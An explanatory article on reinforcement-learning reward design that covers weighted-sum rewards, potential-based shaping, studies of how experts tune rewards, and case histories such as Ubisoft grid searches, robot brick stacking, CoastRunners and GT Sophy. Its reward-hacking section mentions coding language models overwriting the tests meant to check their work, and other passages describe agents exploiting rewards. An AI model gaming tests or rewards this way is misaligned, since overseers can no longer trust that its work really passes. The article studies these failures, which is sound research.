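# When to stop tuning a reward function and restructure the objective

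## What does tuning a reward function involve?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by acting, receiving a number called the reward, and shifting over many attempts towards behaviour that earns more reward. A person usually writes the reward function, the rule that produces this number. In most practical work, the function is a weighted sum. The designer measures several things about the program's behaviour, such as its speed or its collisions, multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds the results.

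Reward tuning means changing those weights until the trained program behaves as the designer wants. It often works. When it fails, the designer may not have found the right weights yet, or the form of the objective may be wrong. If the form is wrong, no weights will help, and the designer has to restructure the objective.

### A robot, a goal and forbidden ground

For example, a delivery robot must cross a floor of square cells to reach a goal cell without touching a freshly laid section on the way. The agent is the robot's control program. The state is the cell the robot occupies, and an action is a move to one of the four neighbouring cells. Training produces a policy, which is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. An episode is one attempt, which ends when the robot reaches the goal or runs out of time.

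The agent does not maximise the reward of any single move. It maximises the return, the sum of rewards over the episode, usually with later rewards discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the sixth move counts for 5.9 and the same reward on the tenth move for 3.9, so discounting already favours short routes. Chance may affect both the robot's moves and their results, so designers compare policies by their average return.

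The general form of a weighted-sum reward is

R = w₁·f₁ + w₂·f₂ + … + wₙ·fₙ

where each f is a reward term (also called a feature) and each w is its weight. For the robot, let f₁ be 1 on the move that reaches the goal, f₂ be 1 on every move, and f₃ be 1 on every move that ends on forbidden ground. All three are 0 otherwise. Rewards for self-driving cars typically have this form too, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), with terms for travel time, collisions, comfort and legal compliance, and so do many of the rubric rewards that developers now use to train language models. The survey advises designers to keep the list of terms short, since each extra one makes tuning harder and may pull against the others.

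### The tuning loop

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a loop in which the designer proposes a reward, trains a policy on it, evaluates the policy's behavior, and revises the reward.

Suppose the robot can go straight across in six moves, two of them onto forbidden cells, or go around in ten. The designer starts with 10 for arriving, −1 per move and −1 per forbidden cell, with no discounting. Going across returns 10 − 6 − 2 = 2 and going around returns 10 − 10 = 0, so the trained robot goes across. The designer sees this and raises the penalty to 3 per forbidden cell. Going across now returns −2 and going around still returns 0, so the robot goes around, as it would with any penalty above 2.

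This is the best case for tuning, because the designer has only one number to change and the behaviour responds to it. Even here, the right penalty depends on other settings. If the forbidden cells come on the third and fourth moves and the designer changes γ to 0.9, the break-even penalty rises from 2 to about 2.5, and a robot with a penalty of 2.2 goes back to crossing the floor.

Real projects have more terms, and no such arithmetic is available. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, points out that tuning is slow and costly because each iteration requires training an agent. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that most practitioners still work by trial and error. Knox and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, object to this practice in principle.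 They argue that the reward is part of the problem statement, so a designer who adjusts it until one algorithm does well has changed the problem to suit a candidate solution. They also suspect that designers usually train the final agent for longer than the ones they tested along the way. If so, the final agent optimizes the reward more strongly than any agent the designer observed.

### The reward design problem

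The designer of the robot does not care about its return. What matters is the share of episodes in which it arrives without touching the new floor. That measure is the task metric, and it may differ from the reward. Singh, Lewis and Barto drew this distinction in 2009, calling the designer's measure "fitness", and it leads to a formal statement of what the tuning loop is trying to solve. In the version that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives, the best reward R* satisfies

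R* ∈ argmax over R in 𝓡 of E[ F( A_M(R) ) ]

𝓡 is the set of candidate rewards. A_M(R) is the policy that learning procedure A produces when trained on R in environment M, and F scores that policy on the task metric. E is the average over training runs, because repeating the same training can produce a different policy.

The formula includes the learning procedure, so the best reward for one algorithm may be a poor one for another. The set 𝓡 matters just as much. A designer who changes only the weights searches only weighted sums of the chosen terms, and the best of these may still be poor.

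### Why not reward the task metric itself?

The obvious reward for the robot is the task metric, which is 1 for a clean arrival and 0 for anything else. Sutton and Barto's standard textbook similarly advises designers to reward what they want achieved, not how they want it achieved. Booth and colleagues observe that designers seldom follow this advice, and that the textbook itself departs from it by adding an exploration bonus for one of its agents.

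Such a reward is sparse. An untrained robot moves more or less at random and receives 0 until it reaches the goal, so until then it has nothing to learn from. There are over a million possible sequences of ten moves, and most of them don't reach the goal. Designers therefore add terms that give feedback along the way, which makes the reward dense. These terms can help even when they reward something the metric doesn't measure. In a small grid task, the agent has to drink before it can eat, and the metric counts only the time it spends fed. The best reward function that Singh, Lewis and Barto found for this task also rewarded drinking.

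Adding rewards to guide learning is called reward shaping, and doing it carelessly can change what the agent learns to do. Suppose the robot earns 10 for arriving and the designer adds 1 for every move that brings it closer to the goal. The straight route now returns 16, but stepping back and forth between two cells for a whole 100-move episode returns 50. With a small enough bonus, the straight route would return more than doing this for the whole episode, but a robot that can keep track of time would still earn the most by stepping back and forth first and arriving on the last move.

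In an early case, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, recounts that feedback for making progress led the agent to ride in circles, collecting the bonus over and over. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a soccer robot whose accumulated bonus for getting the ball can outweigh the reward for scoring. For a similar bicycle example, the slides suggest that balancing the scale of the rewards might fix the problem, but describe this as tricky in practice.

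### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids the problem. The designer picks a potential function Φ, which gives every state a number, typically an estimate of how close it is to the goal. A move from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

(This F is the shaping bonus, not the task metric above.) Moving to a better state pays and moving back costs. Over an episode of T moves the discounted bonuses telescope, each intermediate potential appearing once with a plus and once with a minus, and what remains is

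γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If Φ is zero wherever an episode can end, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot started. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. The same holds for tasks that never end if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, because the first term then shrinks to zero.

Let Φ be minus the number of moves from the robot to the goal, and suppose the robot starts six moves away with γ = 0.9. A step forward gives a bonus of 0.9 × (−5) + 6 = 1.5. A step back then gives 0.9 × (−6) + 5 = −0.4, which is discounted to −0.36. The two bonuses add up to 1.14, but the robot gains nothing overall because the detour delays the bonuses for going straight to the goal by two moves. Those bonuses would have totaled 6 without the detour. The delay reduces them to 0.81 × 6 = 4.86, and 1.14 + 4.86 = 6. Bahrpeyma stresses this point because people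 sometimes say, wrongly, that the theorem rules out any positive bonus around a loop.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward, apart from rescaling the whole reward, may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. An ad hoc bonus may still be harmless in a given task, but this isn't guaranteed, and Booth and colleagues describe ad hoc shaping as typically unsafe.

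The guarantee applies to the best possible policy, not to how fast an agent finds it. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that learning speed still depends on the potential. On a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based terms sped up learning only marginally compared with ordinary shaping but were much more robust to changes in scale. That fits the theory, since a potential multiplied by a constant is still a potential, so changing its weight does not change the optimal policy. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses models that interpret images to help build the potential, and relies on a later result that allows Φ to change during training.

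The theorem also limits what a designer can fix by adding a potential. The potential preserves the optimum of the original reward, even if the designer wants a different one. If the robot's reward favors arriving quickly and has no term for the new floor, no potential will teach the robot to go around it.

### Reward hacking

A robot that shuttles between two cells for the bonus is reward hacking because it earns a high reward without doing what the designer wanted. Reward hacking differs from a failure to learn, in which the agent earns a low reward and also fails to do what the designer wanted.

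Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. The true reward captures what the designer wants, and the proxy is the reward the agent trains on. The pair is hackable if there are two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 when clean. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is not hackable, because it never ranks a worse outcome strictly higher. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, while the true reward ranks it below. A proxy can therefore omit part of the true reward without being hackable, depending on how much the omitted parts are worth together.

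If policies can randomise in any proportion, a pair of rewards meets this standard only if both rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. The standard also counts a pair as hackable even if no training run would ever find the bad policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical test, which compares the trained policy with a base policy such as ordinary human driving. By this test, hacking has occurred if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy achieved. The term "reward hacking" now also covers behaviour in language models, such as coding models overwriting the tests meant to check their work, which *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) lists.

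### New weights, new form, new source

A designer who sees a bad policy can tune the reward by changing only its weights, which keeps the search within the same set 𝓡. The designer can also restructure the objective, which gives the search a different set to choose from. Restructuring can mean adding or removing terms, combining them in some way other than a sum, or replacing the handwritten formula with people's judgements or examples. Raising the robot's penalty from 1 to 3 is tuning, whereas adding a forbidden-ground term to a reward that lacked one is restructuring, even though the result is still a weighted sum.

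Roy surveys the main structural alternatives. A constraint takes a requirement out of the weighted sum and states it as a limit, so that the robot maximises arrivals subject to, say, at most one forbidden step per hundred episodes. A priority ordering makes the agent satisfy the most important objective first and use the others only to choose among the policies that remain. A nonlinear combination lets the value of one term depend on the level of another, and can reach compromises that no weighted sum selects. Preference learning fits a reward to people's judgements about which of two behaviours is better. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations, assuming that the demonstrator was pursuing it well. Behavioural cloning uses no reward and trains the policy to copy what the demonstrator did in each state.

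## How well do experts tune rewards by hand?

A failed round of tuning is stronger evidence that a reward has the wrong form if experts usually find good weights when they exist. A few research groups have measured how often experts do, using tasks small enough that the groups knew the right answer.

In the survey by Booth and colleagues, 22 of the 24 practitioners had refined their latest reward function by trial and error. Seven had seen an agent exploit a loophole and had changed the reward to close it. When an agent stopped improving too early, 13 had changed the reward and 11 had changed the learning algorithm or its settings; some had done both. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* reports that rewards were designed by trial and error in all eight self-driving publications whose authors described their process.

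### Four numbers to set

Booth and colleagues ran their experiments on Hungry Thirsty, a version of Singh, Lewis and Barto's eating and drinking task. The agent acts for 200 steps on a small grid with a few walls, food in one corner and water in another. On each step it moves, eats or drinks. Eating keeps it fed for one step, and it cannot eat while thirsty. After drinking, it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again on each step. As before, the task metric counts the time spent fed, so an agent with a good policy eats until it gets thirsty, goes to the water, drinks and returns to the food.

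The reward depends only on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty, which leaves the designer four numbers to set:

| State | Task metric used as a reward | One expert's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1.0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Fed but thirsty | 1 | −0.35 |
| Fed and not thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |

The task metric is [0, 0, 1, 1], in the order of the rows. A designer could choose these four numbers as the reward, so the form of the reward can't be the reason a designer fails at this task.

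### Overfitting a reward to an algorithm

Designers usually test a reward with one algorithm and one group of settings, so it may not work well with others. Booth and colleagues call a reward overfit if another reward does worse in the conditions the designer tested but better across the wider range.

To see how common this is, they gave each of the four numbers one of nine values between −1 and 1. After dropping the combinations that clearly rewarded the wrong behaviour, they had 5,196 reward functions. They trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, a simple standard algorithm, and ranked the reward functions by how much time the agents spent fed over 2,000 training episodes. Then they changed one setting and ranked the reward functions again.

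They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. τ was 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, 0.04 between 0.99 and 0.5, and 0.12 between 0.8 and 0.5. It was 0.11 between learning rates of 0.25 and 0.05, where the learning rate sets how far each new experience shifts the agent's estimates. Leaving ties aside, a τ of 0.07 means that a reward that beats another at one setting has a 53.5% chance of beating it at the other. The reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] kept agents fed for between 87,000 and 102,000 of the 400,000 training steps at a discount factor of 0.8, but for only 5,000 to 20,000 at 0.99.

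Part of this is unsurprising, because changing the discount factor can change which policy is best, as it did for the delivery robot. Changing the learning rate can't, so the low correlation in that case must come from differences in how quickly and reliably agents learn. Those differences affect the ranking because it counts the time agents spend fed throughout training, not only at the end.

A reward can still work well across several settings despite the low correlations. Booth and colleagues took the best reward at each setting and tested it against the top three from another setting. The local reward won clearly in 16 of 18 comparisons. In both exceptions, the other reward was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], which had ranked first at a discount factor of 0.99. It did at least as well as the best local rewards at 0.8 and 0.5, but lost at the higher learning rate. This reward is the task metric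 multiplied by 0.55, minus 0.05 on every step. Because every episode has the same length, it ranks policies by total fed time exactly as the metric does.

A reward that works well with one learning algorithm may work poorly with another. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 107 rewards that experts had written by hand, using Q-learning and three neural-network algorithms, PPO, A2C and DDQN. The correlation between the rewards' performance under one algorithm and under another ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. It was highest between PPO and A2C, and for both of those the best reward was the task metric itself. With the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], agents were fed for an average of 232,055 steps under DDQN and 107 under A2C. The gap narrowed but remained large when the researchers repeated the test with 30 more runs.

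Similar dependence appears outside gridworlds. Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024) studied Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft must land between two flags, in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*. They varied one reward weight and one algorithm setting at a time, with 100 values of each. The best weight on distance to the pad varied a lot with the algorithm settings, the best weight on velocity varied less, and the best weight on tilt hardly changed. On a second task, in which a simulated robot arm wipes a table, tuning the algorithm helped more than tuning the reward. Tuning only the reward weights raised the score from 101 to 108, out of a maximum of 142, while keeping the default weights and tuning only the algorithm's settings raised it to 132.

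Some rewards need much less precise tuning. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) trains simulated computer users, built on biomechanical models of the arm, and reports good behaviour over a fairly wide range of weights. With no penalty for effort, varying the weight on distance to the target across three orders of magnitude made hardly any difference. Performance was more sensitive to the effort weight, and the simulated users failed the task when it was too large. A likely reason is that getting closer to the target and reaching it require the same movements, so their relative weights matter little, whereas saving effort competes with both.

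### Thirty experts, one hour each

Booth and colleagues also observed 30 people with research experience or in-depth coursework in reinforcement learning, 17 of them doctoral students. Each had an hour to train the best Hungry Thirsty agent they could. Participants chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings, then revised their choices after seeing the results. The ten best would earn a $10 bonus. Food and water moved to new corners each time a participant trained an agent, and the reward had to work in every layout.

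The researchers then checked the submitted rewards with value iteration, which calculates a near-optimal policy directly, so they could tell a faulty reward from a training run that went badly. 25 of the 30 rewards led to the right behaviour when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. This means 53% of the experts had submitted a reward that failed to encode the task. Four of the first 12 participants succeeded on a 6 × 6 grid. Seeing them struggle, Booth and colleagues shrank the grid to 4 × 4, and 10 of the remaining 18 succeeded.

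Although every available algorithm could learn from the task metric alone, 97% of participants shaped the reward. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average. Twenty-two tried more than one and ended with a reward that was valid in at least the easy layouts. Of these, 15 had discarded a reward that did clearly better than their final choice under a standard version of PPO, A2C or DDQN. One participant tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with DDQN, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031.

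The figure of 15 out of 22 needs some care because a discarded reward counted if it won under any one of the three algorithms, by a margin that works out to four fed steps per episode. The participants were also trying to do well with their own algorithm and settings, which this test set aside. Their choices may have made sense for the contest but produced rewards that nobody else should reuse.

### A reward that pays the agent to wait

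The expert whose reward appears in the table explained aloud that being fed and not thirsty is best, so it gets 1, and being hungry and thirsty is worst, so it gets −1. Of the two states in between, the expert ranked being hungry but not thirsty above being fed but thirsty. This ranking is reasonable, since an agent that isn't thirsty can go and eat. But the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever.

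Adding up the rewards shows why. An agent at the water that becomes thirsty can drink at once, so it is thirsty on at most about one step in eleven. It therefore averages at least

(10 × 0.3 − 1) / 11 ≈ 0.18

per step, or about 36 over an episode, without ever eating.

Now suppose the food is in the opposite corner, nine steps away, and the agent gets there without becoming thirsty. The walk earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7. The agent then eats for an average of ten steps before thirst stops it, earning 1 on each of the first nine and −0.35 on the last, for a total of 8.65. It loses 9 walking back hungry and thirsty, then earns 0.3 on the first step after drinking. The trip returns 2.65 over 29 steps, while staying at the water for 29 steps returns at least 5.3. This is also a lucky trip, because the agent has only a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of walking nine steps without becoming thirsty.

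The 0.3 reward was meant to mark a good position from which to go and eat. Because the agent collects it on every step, it rewards the agent for standing still, which earns nothing under the task metric.

Distance also explains why some faulty rewards pass a designer's checks. Another participant's reward, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], is valid when food and water are in adjacent corners but keeps the agent at the water when they are in opposite corners. On the 4 × 4 grid, adjacent corners can be three steps apart, which gives the agent a 73% chance of making the trip before it becomes thirsty. A designer who happened to test only adjacent-corner layouts would miss the fault. This participant had even remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a mistake, because the agent would rather stay at the water and collect it than look for food.

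Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants described their task as rating how good each state is, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. They consider this mismatch the main cause of the invalid rewards. Knox and Stone had found the same habit in 2015 among non-experts who trained agents by giving them feedback. Such ratings suit a shaping potential, which rewards improvement, better than a reward function.

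People also have trouble seeing such faults in rewards that others have written. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) showed 11 practitioners pairs of Hungry Thirsty rewards written by participants in the earlier study, along with 12 example episodes ranked from best to worst. When asked which reward would train the better agent, the practitioners chose correctly 65% of the time, and six of the 11 did no better than guessing. They chose correctly 93% of the time when they also saw the trajectory alignment coefficient, which measures how closely a reward's ranking of the episodes matches the given one.

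In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) asked people without AI expertise to write rewards that would reproduce a behaviour they had seen on video, such as a robot moving a suitcase. They succeeded 47% of the time in the main study and 67% in two smaller variants, which is no worse than the experts did on Hungry Thirsty. But these tasks involved no chance, and the agent could not get stuck in a loop, so participants did not face the problem that most of the experts ran into. The result therefore fits the explanation that people find accumulation hard.

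### Eight weights on Lunar Lander

Choosing between two finished rewards is easier than setting weights from scratch. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 practitioners with master's degrees or doctorates the eight weights of the Lunar Lander reward to tune. Four of the reward's terms measure step-to-step changes in distance to the pad, speed, tilt and leg contact. The other four mark side-engine use, main-engine use, a crash and a safe landing.

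One researcher acted as the domain expert and picked the better clip in each of 148 pairs of landing attempts. Participants saw 15 of these pairs. Whenever they changed a weight, they saw the return their reward gave each clip, so they could check whether the preferred clip had the higher return. Five participants had only this information, and the other six also saw the alignment score. Training takes too long to do during a session, so the researchers trained the agents afterwards and measured how often they touched down on the pad over 125 landings per reward.

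| Group | Weight adjustments | Alignment score | Landing success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without score | 8 | 0.68 | 0 |
| Without score | 21 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Without score | 79 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Without score | 54 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Without score | 86 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| With score | 19 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| With score | 5 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| With score | 16 | 0.42 | 0 |
| With score | 55 | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| With score | 80 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
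| With score | 89 | 0.81 | 0.99 |

The average was 0.20 without the score, after about 50 adjustments, and 0.63 with it, after about 44. Participants who saw the score also reported a lighter workload. Making more adjustments didn't guarantee success, since one person failed completely after 79 and another succeeded after five.

The submitted weights contained several different mistakes. Three participants gave an important term the wrong sign: one rewarded crashing, and two rewarded moving away from the pad. All three scored 0. The two other participants who scored 0 chose sensible signs, but one set the penalty for each step of main-engine use to a tenth of the distance weight, and the other set it to a quarter. Among the five who scored 0.6 or more, this penalty was at most one fortieth of the distance weight. The distance term measures only the change since the previous step, which is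 small, while the engine term is 1 on every step the engine runs. An engine penalty that looks minor may therefore have outweighed the reward for approaching the pad. The remaining participant rewarded only a safe landing and set every other weight to zero, which created a sparse-reward problem.

The alignment score is an imperfect predictor of whether an agent will land on the pad. An agent trained on a reward that scored 0.68 never landed there, while one trained on a reward that scored 0.62 always did. The difference between the groups is statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the average of 0.20 comes from one success and four zeros. One more success in that group would have doubled its average and made the difference no longer significant.

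### How far these results reach

Neither main study closely resembles a working project. Booth and colleagues had a reasonable number of participants, but they were mostly students, and each had an hour to work on the same task. The Lunar Lander participants couldn't see how a trained agent behaved, which is the evidence designers normally rely on. Engineers on real projects have weeks or months and can investigate failures in more depth, but they also face more reward terms, slower training and often no agreed task metric, so it isn't obvious whether their success rate would be higher or lower.

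Both studies also gave participants reward terms that were sufficient for the task. Muslimani and colleagues assume this, and it holds for Lunar Lander, where an agent trained on the default reward lands on the pad every time. In Hungry Thirsty, the task metric itself was available. The experts who failed could therefore have built a good reward from the terms they had, so the studies cannot show how often this is impossible in practice.

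These results do suggest that a single failed attempt at tuning is weak evidence that the reward function's form is wrong. Suppose a designer thinks the form is equally likely to be right or wrong. Tuning always fails if the form is wrong and, going by the Hungry Thirsty experts, fails about 53% of the time if it is right. One failure should then raise the designer's estimate that the form is wrong from 50% to 1 / 1.53, or about 65%. With the failure rate of the unaided Lunar Lander group, four out of five, the estimate rises only to 56%.

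## Which robot and game projects got stuck, and which got through?

One failed attempt at tuning is weak evidence that a reward has the wrong form, but some teams have failed hundreds of times. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments at the video game company Ubisoft in training a character to cross an arena and reach a goal tile. On the way, the character had to look at a marker 90% of the time, stay off lava 99% of the time and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time.

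### The Ubisoft grid searches

The character earned 1 for reaching the goal, which ended the episode, and a small shaping bonus for getting closer to it. Call this main reward R. Roy and colleagues then subtracted a penalty on every step on which the character broke a requirement:

R′ = R − w₁·(not looking) − w₂·(in lava) − w₃·(out of energy)

Each bracket is 1 if the character is breaking that requirement and 0 otherwise. The character learns to ignore a requirement if its penalty is too small, and stops making progress on the main task if the penalty is too large.

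To see how often good weights occur, the researchers chose seven values for each penalty, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained a separate agent on each combination. They began with the marker alone, then added lava, then energy. Each agent trained for 3 million steps and then played 1,000 test episodes.

| Requirements | Training runs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | All met the requirement, and many also navigated well |
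| Marker and lava | 49 | Two met both requirements and navigated well |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | None met all three and navigated well |

Lava interferes with navigation much more than the marker does, because lava lies in the character's path, whereas the character can face one way while moving another. One successful run combined a penalty of 0.1 with one of 2, and the other combined a penalty of 0.25 with one of 1. If the largest search reused the same seven values, as the description suggests, it tried each of these pairs with seven different energy penalties. All 14 of those runs failed, so weights that worked for two terms seem to have stopped working when a third was added.

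The 343 failures weren't independent, so they aren't the overwhelming evidence against the form that the reasoning at the end of the last section would suggest. All the runs used the same learning algorithm, the same training length and the same few values, so one poor choice could have spoiled every run.

The grid was coarse. Its seven values span a hundredfold range, so neighboring values differ by a factor of about 2.2 on average, and the two successful pairs are roughly one such step apart in each weight. A workable region that small could easily fall between grid points once there is a third weight to set. The range may also have been wrong. One of the successful pairs used the smallest penalty on the grid, 0.1, so better settings may lie below it. That penalty is not small in this arena. With the discount factor of 0.9 that Roy and colleagues used, a penalty of 0.1 on every step adds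 up to as much as 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1, the same as the reward for reaching the goal.

The runs were also short, and the researchers trained only one agent per setting, so luck may explain some of the failures and both successes. They later trained an agent in the same arena for 10 million steps, with constraints in place of the fixed penalties. That agent reached the goal while meeting five requirements, including these three, so a single policy can do everything the designers wanted. But the comparison doesn't show how well fixed penalties would have worked with the longer training.

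Each new requirement multiplies the number of runs in the search by seven, so tuning all five this way would take 16,807 runs. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that expert knowledge or a better search strategy would reduce the burden, but they doubt that either would remove it.

### Tuning without a formula for success

The Ubisoft researchers could at least calculate whether a run had succeeded, which developers of commercial games often can't do. Jacob, Devlin and Hofmann (2020), in *Its Unwieldy and It Takes a Lot of Time*, interviewed 17 people who create game agents such as opponents and teammates. They judged an agent by whether it was fun, which someone has to determine by playing or watching.

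The interviewees found it tedious to tune many numeric parameters and had trouble seeing what each one did. Reinforcement learning added days of delay between versions, and some agents exploited their rewards. At one day per run, 343 runs in sequence would take most of a year, and then somebody would have to judge 343 agents. These interviews are good evidence of what makes tuning slow, but they don't show how many projects failed because of it.

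### Stacking bricks with a robot arm

A clear measure of success doesn't guarantee that an agent can learn from it. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds, or 150 steps. The obvious reward, 1 on every step on which the bricks are stacked, is sparse, so the researchers added rewards for earlier stages:

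| Reward | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 1 for stacking | No progress |
| Also 0.25 for grasping the brick | Learned to grasp, but slowly |
| Also 0.125 for reaching the brick | Learned to grasp much sooner, but not to stack |
| Also graded rewards for getting closer at each stage | Learned to stack |

Popov and colleagues ran into several failures while designing these rewards. In one case, the agent learned to hold the first brick in a way that made stacking impossible. In another, it flipped the brick over because the grasping reward measured the brick's height from the wrong point. In a third case, it picked up the brick but never stacked it, because it would have lost the grasping reward before earning the stacking reward.

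A rough calculation shows why an agent can earn more by holding the brick than by trying to stack it. Suppose the agent has the brick and 100 steps remain. Holding it until the end earns 100 × 0.25 = 25. Suppose also that a stacking attempt takes ten steps, which earn nothing, and that the agent earns nothing more if it fails. A successful attempt then earns 90 × 1 = 90, so trying is worthwhile only if the agent succeeds more than 25/90, or 28%, of the time. A skilled agent would stack the brick, but a beginner does better by holding it and so never gets the practice it needs.

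Reweighting could help with this failure. If stacking earned 10 per step instead of 1, a success rate below 3% would be enough. But no positive weight would correct a grasping reward that measures from the wrong point on the brick. The version that finally worked added a term that rose from 0.25 to 0.5 as the held brick approached its target position.

Popov and colleagues then found they could drop most of these rewards by changing where episodes began. They took a controller that could already do the task, ran it for a random number of steps and let the learning agent take over from there. Some episodes therefore started just before the bricks came together. With these starts, every agent learned the whole task from the stacking reward alone, within a million steps. The stacking reward had measured the right thing, but agents had trouble reaching it. However, this method needs a controller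 or a person who can already do at least part of the task.

The learning algorithm also mattered. On an easier version of the task, in which the arm starts with the brick in its gripper, the standard algorithm made no progress towards stacking in a million steps. When the researchers had it update its networks 40 times per step instead of once, the first agents succeeded after 200,000 steps with the same reward. A designer who had seen only the first result might have rewritten a reward that was already adequate.

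A physical robot later learned a similar task with modest changes to the reward. In *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2018), a Sawyer robot arm that was already holding a Lego block had to press it onto another. The researchers added one term that rewarded accuracy more strongly as the block neared its final position, and another that rewarded pushing down to overcome friction between the blocks. Both terms rewarded movements that stacking requires anyway. The robot first succeeded after half an hour, and its behaviour settled within two hours. This task was easier than Popov's because the robot didn't have to find or grasp anything.

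### A bad reward without a tuning loop

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that played CoastRunners, a boat racing game. The researchers used the game's own score as the reward, assuming it would reflect progress in the race. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and didn't finish the course, but scored 20% more than human players on average.

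Circling the lagoon is reward hacking, but it isn't an example of failed tuning, because OpenAI describes only one reward and its result, with no attempt to adjust it. The reward was a single score, so there were no separate weights to adjust, and multiplying it by a constant would have left circling just as attractive. A designer would have had to add something to the reward, such as a term for progress around the course.

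### GT Sophy learns to race

GT Sophy, a racing agent that Sony AI built for the driving game *Gran Turismo*, is one of the best-documented cases of a team repeatedly getting a reward wrong and eventually succeeding. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy, Five Years On* (2026) describes the reward as the product of years of iterative design. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, say that reinforcement learning experts and game designers helped with it.

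The version they list has eight terms. One rewards progress along the track and another rewards overtaking. The other six penalise leaving the track, hitting a wall, hitting other cars (two terms) and jerky steering (two terms).

Handling collisions was the hardest part. The agent had to race closely enough to win, but human stewards could penalise it for causing a crash. Stewards judge each incident in context, and Sony AI had neither a precise rule for assigning blame nor enough labelled examples to train a model to do it. Gran Turismo's website quotes the project lead, Peter Wurman, as saying that the team had underestimated how hard it would be to keep the agent from being too aggressive or too timid.

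Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes how the team first penalised its agent for every collision, whoever caused it. The agent became too cautious, braking near other cars and giving way when they approached. To demonstrate the problem, the team trained another agent with very large penalties, and it pulled over, waited for everyone to pass and then drove round alone.

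The team next wrote rules that penalised only collisions the agent had caused. Every version had a loophole that let the agent hit other cars without being penalised. Just over a week before a public race against some of the world's best players in July 2021, the agents were still ramming opponents out of the way. Expert players at the game's developer, Polyphony Digital, warned that stewards would disqualify the agents.

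In the remaining week, the team combined the two approaches. A small penalty for any contact closed the loopholes. A second penalty grew with the square of the relative speed when the agent hit a car from behind. On one track, a third penalty applied to collisions that were probably the agent's fault, such as sideswiping a car on a straight. The team trained new agents and picked the best. In the July event, these agents received two collision penalties and a warning, while the human drivers received one penalty, and the agents lost the team competition 86–70. After further changes, GT Sophy won the October rematch 104–52.

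Penalising every collision had made the early agents timid, but later agents raced confidently with such a penalty. Sony AI attributes this to better driving and better training opponents. Suppose that racing alongside another car is worth 1 to the agent but leads to a collision 10% of the time. The agent should back off if the penalty is above 10. If better driving reduces the risk to 2%, it should back off only if the penalty is above 50. A penalty of 20 would therefore make the weaker driver timid but not the better one.

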